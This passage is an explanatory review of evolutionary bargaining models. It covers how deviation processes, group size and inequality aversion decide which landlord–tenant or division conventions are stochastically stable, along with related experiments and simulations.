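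Young's players are equally likely to make any mistake, including offering the other side its best possible contract. A side that gets only a small fraction of its maximum payoff will abandon the convention after a few such offers. A convention is therefore hardest to leave when both sides get similar fractions of their maximum payoffs.

In another of Young's models, players make demands as in Schelling's $100 puzzle, and the long-run outcome is the division with the largest Nash product. If players care only about their own money and value each dollar equally, that division is $50 each, so an even split can emerge without inequality aversion or a focal point. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, let some players anticipate the others' best responses. The result still held as long as everyone was equally well informed about past play.

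However, neither solution is designed to give both sides equal amounts. If one side could get at most 60 and the other at most 120, giving each side half of its maximum would leave them with 30 and 60.

### When people deviate on purpose

If mistakes are random in the example with landlords and tenants, the unequal convention is most likely to end because landlords accidentally offer tenants a better deal, not because tenants demand one. Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010), however, argue in *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play* that people who defy a convention usually do so because they want something better. In their model, people deviate only towards contracts that would benefit their own side.

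This makes no difference to the prediction for the 100 landlords and 100 tenants, since it takes 59 tenants to end the unequal convention and 72 landlords to end the equal one. It can change the prediction when there are more contracts. Naidu and colleagues give an example in which three contracts pay the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. If deviations are random mistakes, play settles in the long run on 12 and 20, which gives each side a third of its maximum. It settles on 5 and 60, the contract with the largest Nash product, if deviations are intentional.

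With three conventions, the stochastically stable one is the one the population can reach from the other two with the fewest total deviations, using the easiest routes. Finding the convention that is hardest to leave isn't always enough, because two can tie. If each side has 100 people who deviate intentionally, leaving either 5 and 60 or 36 and 1 takes about 75 deviations, while leaving 12 and 20 takes about 71. The totals for reaching each convention from the other two are about 146 for 5 and 60, 150 for 12 and 20, and 171 for 36 and 1, so 5 and 60 is stochastically stable.

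In *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, Hwang, Lim and colleagues also consider that people may deviate less often when they would lose more by doing so. Under the logit choice rule, a standard formula for this, the probability of a deviation falls exponentially with the payoff lost. Combining the two distinctions gives four models. To compare them, suppose that giving one side t leaves the other with 120 − t²/30, so the first side can get at most 60 and the second at most 120.

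| How people deviate | In any direction | Only to demand more |
|---|---|---|
| All deviations equally likely | 37 and 74 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 35 and 80 (Nash product) |
| Costly deviations less likely | 40 and 67 (a new "logit" solution) | 47 and 47 (equal payoffs) |

All four populations consist of selfish people who face the same possible divisions. They differ only in how people depart from their best responses, yet the richer side's payoff ranges from 47 to 80.

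The equal division in the last cell follows from how often each side deviates. When people demand only slightly more than they have, about half of one side must do so before the other side gives way, whatever the current convention. Since every convention takes about the same number of deviations to overturn, its stability depends on how often people deviate. Someone who defies a convention risks losing what it gives them, so the poorer side has less to lose and deviates more often. The most stable convention is therefore the one that gives the poorer side as much as possible. This argument assumes that the two sides are equally large and that losing a given number of payoff units deters everyone equally, so changing the units of one side's payoffs would change the prediction.

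Where play settles also depends on the game. In Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2017), *Positive feedback in coordination games*, players make demands as in the $100 puzzle, so someone who asks for too little still gets paid. If people are less likely to deviate when they would lose more by it, play settles on the division with the largest Nash product when they deviate in any direction, and on a more equal one when they deviate only to demand more.

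Hwang, Lim and colleagues also looked at how people deviate. They had 100 participants in Hong Kong play a five-strategy contract game in five sessions, each with two groups of ten and 200 rounds. Participants saw only their own payoffs, so they could not apply a fairness norm or compare earnings. More than 90% of choices were best responses. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 (83%) were towards a contract that would pay the participant at least as much, compared with about 62% expected if participants had deviated at random. Participants also deviated more often when they had less to lose.

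On this evidence, Hwang, Lim and colleagues consider equal payoffs the most likely long-run outcome of the four, but only one of their sessions ended there. Three ended at the division with the largest Nash product and one at the Kalai-Smorodinsky division. They warn that one can infer nothing about the long run from 200 rounds. In three pilot sessions, participants could see the other side's payoffs, and all three reached the most equal convention within a few rounds. A preference or norm that people bring with them may therefore determine which convention they reach long before rare deviations have any effect.

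### How unequal conventions persist

So far the two sides have been equally large. In Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, the poor outnumber the rich, which works against them. Suppose there are 130 tenants and 100 landlords, and people deviate only in their own side's interest. Ending the unequal convention still takes just over 58% of tenants, which is now 76 people, while ending the equal convention still takes 72 landlords. The unequal convention is now harder to leave, even though it produces a smaller total payoff and is not risk dominant.

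In this example, the unequal convention is stable once there are more than about 1.22 tenants per landlord. Large groups are at a disadvantage because, when people act independently, a large majority of a big group rarely deviates at the same time, just as a hundred coin tosses are less likely than ten to come up at least 70% heads. Groups whose members seldom deviate are also at a disadvantage.

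The survival of the unequal convention depends on both group size and the rich being reluctant to deviate against their own interest. Without that reluctance, their mistakes will end the convention. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles measure it with an exponent, ι. If people deviate in their group's favour with probability ε, they deviate against it with probability ε to the power of ι. In the example, ι must be above 2.5 for the unequal convention to last. This means that if people deviate in their group's favour 10% of the time, they must deviate against it less than about 0.3% of the time.

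An experiment by Lim and Neary, which Hwang, Naidu and Bowles cite, gives some idea of realistic values of ι. Subjects deviated 20.85% of the time when the best response was the strategy they liked less, but only 2.25% of the time when it was the one they preferred. These rates imply an ι of about 2.4, so the equal convention in the example would narrowly survive.

Hwang, Naidu and Bowles apply the model to conventions such as segregated seating on buses in the American South. They show that unequal conventions can also persist in networks, particularly when the poor deal mostly with people nearby and the rich have wider contacts. They assume people deviate independently, but acknowledge that real acts of defiance are probably correlated. A union or a boycott can get thousands of people to deviate together, which removes much of the disadvantage of being a large group.

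Inequality aversion also makes the unequal convention less stable. If everyone has an α and a β of 0.2, the unequal contract is worth 10 to a tenant and 60 to a landlord, and it is stable only if there are more than 1.53 tenants per landlord, up from 1.22. If the tenants' α is above 0.4, they prefer no contract at all, and the unequal convention disappears.

Unequal conventions can also arise between groups that contribute equally. In Brian Skyrms's simulations of a single population, more starting points led to an even split than to any other stable outcome. But *Inequity and Inequality in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) models distinct social groups and finds that unequal conventions are much more likely to emerge than equal ones. People can use a visible difference such as gender to coordinate on who demands more.

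### Would a dislike of inequality survive?

Over a long enough time, preferences may change along with behaviour. People who turn down money because others would get more seem bound to lose out to selfish people, and economists test this with the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, players choose according to their preferences but reproduce, or attract imitators, according to how much money they earn. An analyst first works out how each pair of types will play the utility game, then uses the resulting money payoffs to calculate which type will spread.

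Where play settles depends largely on whether players can recognise one another's preferences. In the Battle of the Sexes from earlier, selfish players give in to anyone they know to be envious. A lone envious player in a selfish population therefore earns 5 per game, while selfish players in the mixed equilibrium average only 5/6. Envy spreads, but envious players get nothing when they meet one another, so their advantage shrinks as they become more common and disappears when they make up about 81% of the population.

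Now suppose players know how common envy is but not who is envious. As long as fewer than 5/6 of players are envious, selfish players adjust how often they insist, and everyone earns 5/6. Above that level, selfish players earn more by giving in. Hidden envy therefore never gives a player an advantage in this game.

The literature Torsell reviews shows a similar but less uniform pattern. Güth and Yaari, who introduced the approach in 1992, found that a willingness to reject low ultimatum offers could spread if players could recognise it. Huck and Oechssler found that this willingness could persist in a simplified ultimatum game even when players knew only how common each type was. In Kim and Lee's (2023) model of bargaining over a sum of unknown size, inequality aversion spread only when players knew each other's type.

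Torsell's own model does not require players to recognise anyone's type. Pairs play 50 rounds of the game described earlier, in which each player claims 2.5, 5 or 7.5 out of 10 units. They start with random expectations, keep count of their partner's claims, and choose the best response to that record. The table shows each type's average total earnings when the single parameter for envy and guilt is 0.25.

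| Player's type | Partner is selfish | Partner is inequality-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Inequality-averse | 236 | 234 |

Inequality-averse players earn more whichever type they meet, so they eventually take over under any process in which better-paid types grow faster. They took over in 990 of 1,000 simulations with populations of 200. The selfish type won only when it started with a very large majority.

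This advantage has two causes. Inequality-averse players claim half in a wider range of circumstances, so two of them agree after about 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 6.1 for two selfish players. They are also less willing to accept the small share. Of pairs with one player of each type, about 90% settle on an even split, 7% on a division that favours the inequality-averse player and 2% on one that favours the selfish player.

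The advantage is larger when the unequal claims players can make are 1 and 9, but almost vanishes when they are 4 and 6. Torsell also points out that the model includes only two types and one game, and that inequality aversion might be a handicap elsewhere.

In *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, Güth and Napel (2006) combine two games that have opposite effects on inequality aversion when studied separately. They find that which preferences survive depends on the combination and on the form of inequality aversion.

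The combined effect of envy and guilt on someone's earnings depends on which games they play. Suppose someone with an α (envy) of 1 and a β (guilt) of 0.6 lives among selfish people who know this, and sometimes responds to ultimatum offers and sometimes acts as a dictator. With $100 at stake, envy raises their earnings in each ultimatum game from almost nothing to about $33, while guilt costs them $50 in each dictator game. They earn more than a selfish person would only if they are a responder more than 1.5 times as often as a dictator. Nobody has reliably counted how often people face each kind of situation, so such models can show how inequality aversion might survive, but can't predict how common it will be.

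### How long is the long run?

Stochastic stability describes what happens when mistakes are extremely rare and time is unlimited. In the original example, if each of the 100 landlords has a 10% chance of making a mistake in any season, the chance that at least 29 do so in the same season, enough to end the unequal convention, is about one in ten million. With ten people on each side, only three landlords need to make a mistake, and the chance of that is about 7%.

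In a large population where anyone may meet anyone else, the best forecast for the next few decades is that the present convention will continue, whether or not it is stochastically stable. Change can come much faster when people deal mainly with a few neighbours, because a few deviations can change the convention in one neighbourhood, and the new convention can then spread. The relevance of the long-run prediction therefore depends on who deals with whom.

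The forecast also depends on assumptions about mistakes that are hard to check. In the example, the equal convention is stable because leaving it takes 42 mistakes, compared with 29 for the unequal convention. But if people under the equal convention made each mistake with probability √ε instead of ε, 42 mistakes would be as likely as 21 at the old rate, and the unequal convention would be the stable one. Naidu and colleagues quote the economists Bergin and Lipman, who called for research on which error processes are reasonable. The Hong Kong experiment provides some evidence, but students' error rates over two hours may be a poor guide to tenants' error rates over a lifetime.

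Some broader predictions don't depend on these details. In *The Evolution of Social Norms*, Young (2015) expects conventions to last a long time and then change suddenly. Foot binding in China, for example, lasted for centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation. He also expects people within a community to behave more alike than their circumstances would suggest, while similar communities may have different conventions.

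Young reports that landowners and tenants tend to settle on standard farm contracts, such as a 50–50 division of the crop, although differences in land quality and in the parties' other opportunities should produce more variety. In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, a study of Illinois farming, Young and Burke (2000) propose that once such terms become standard, they shape what people consider fair. If so, a preference for equal division may partly result from the convention it seems to explain, and a researcher who measures that preference can't assume it would stay the same if the convention changed.
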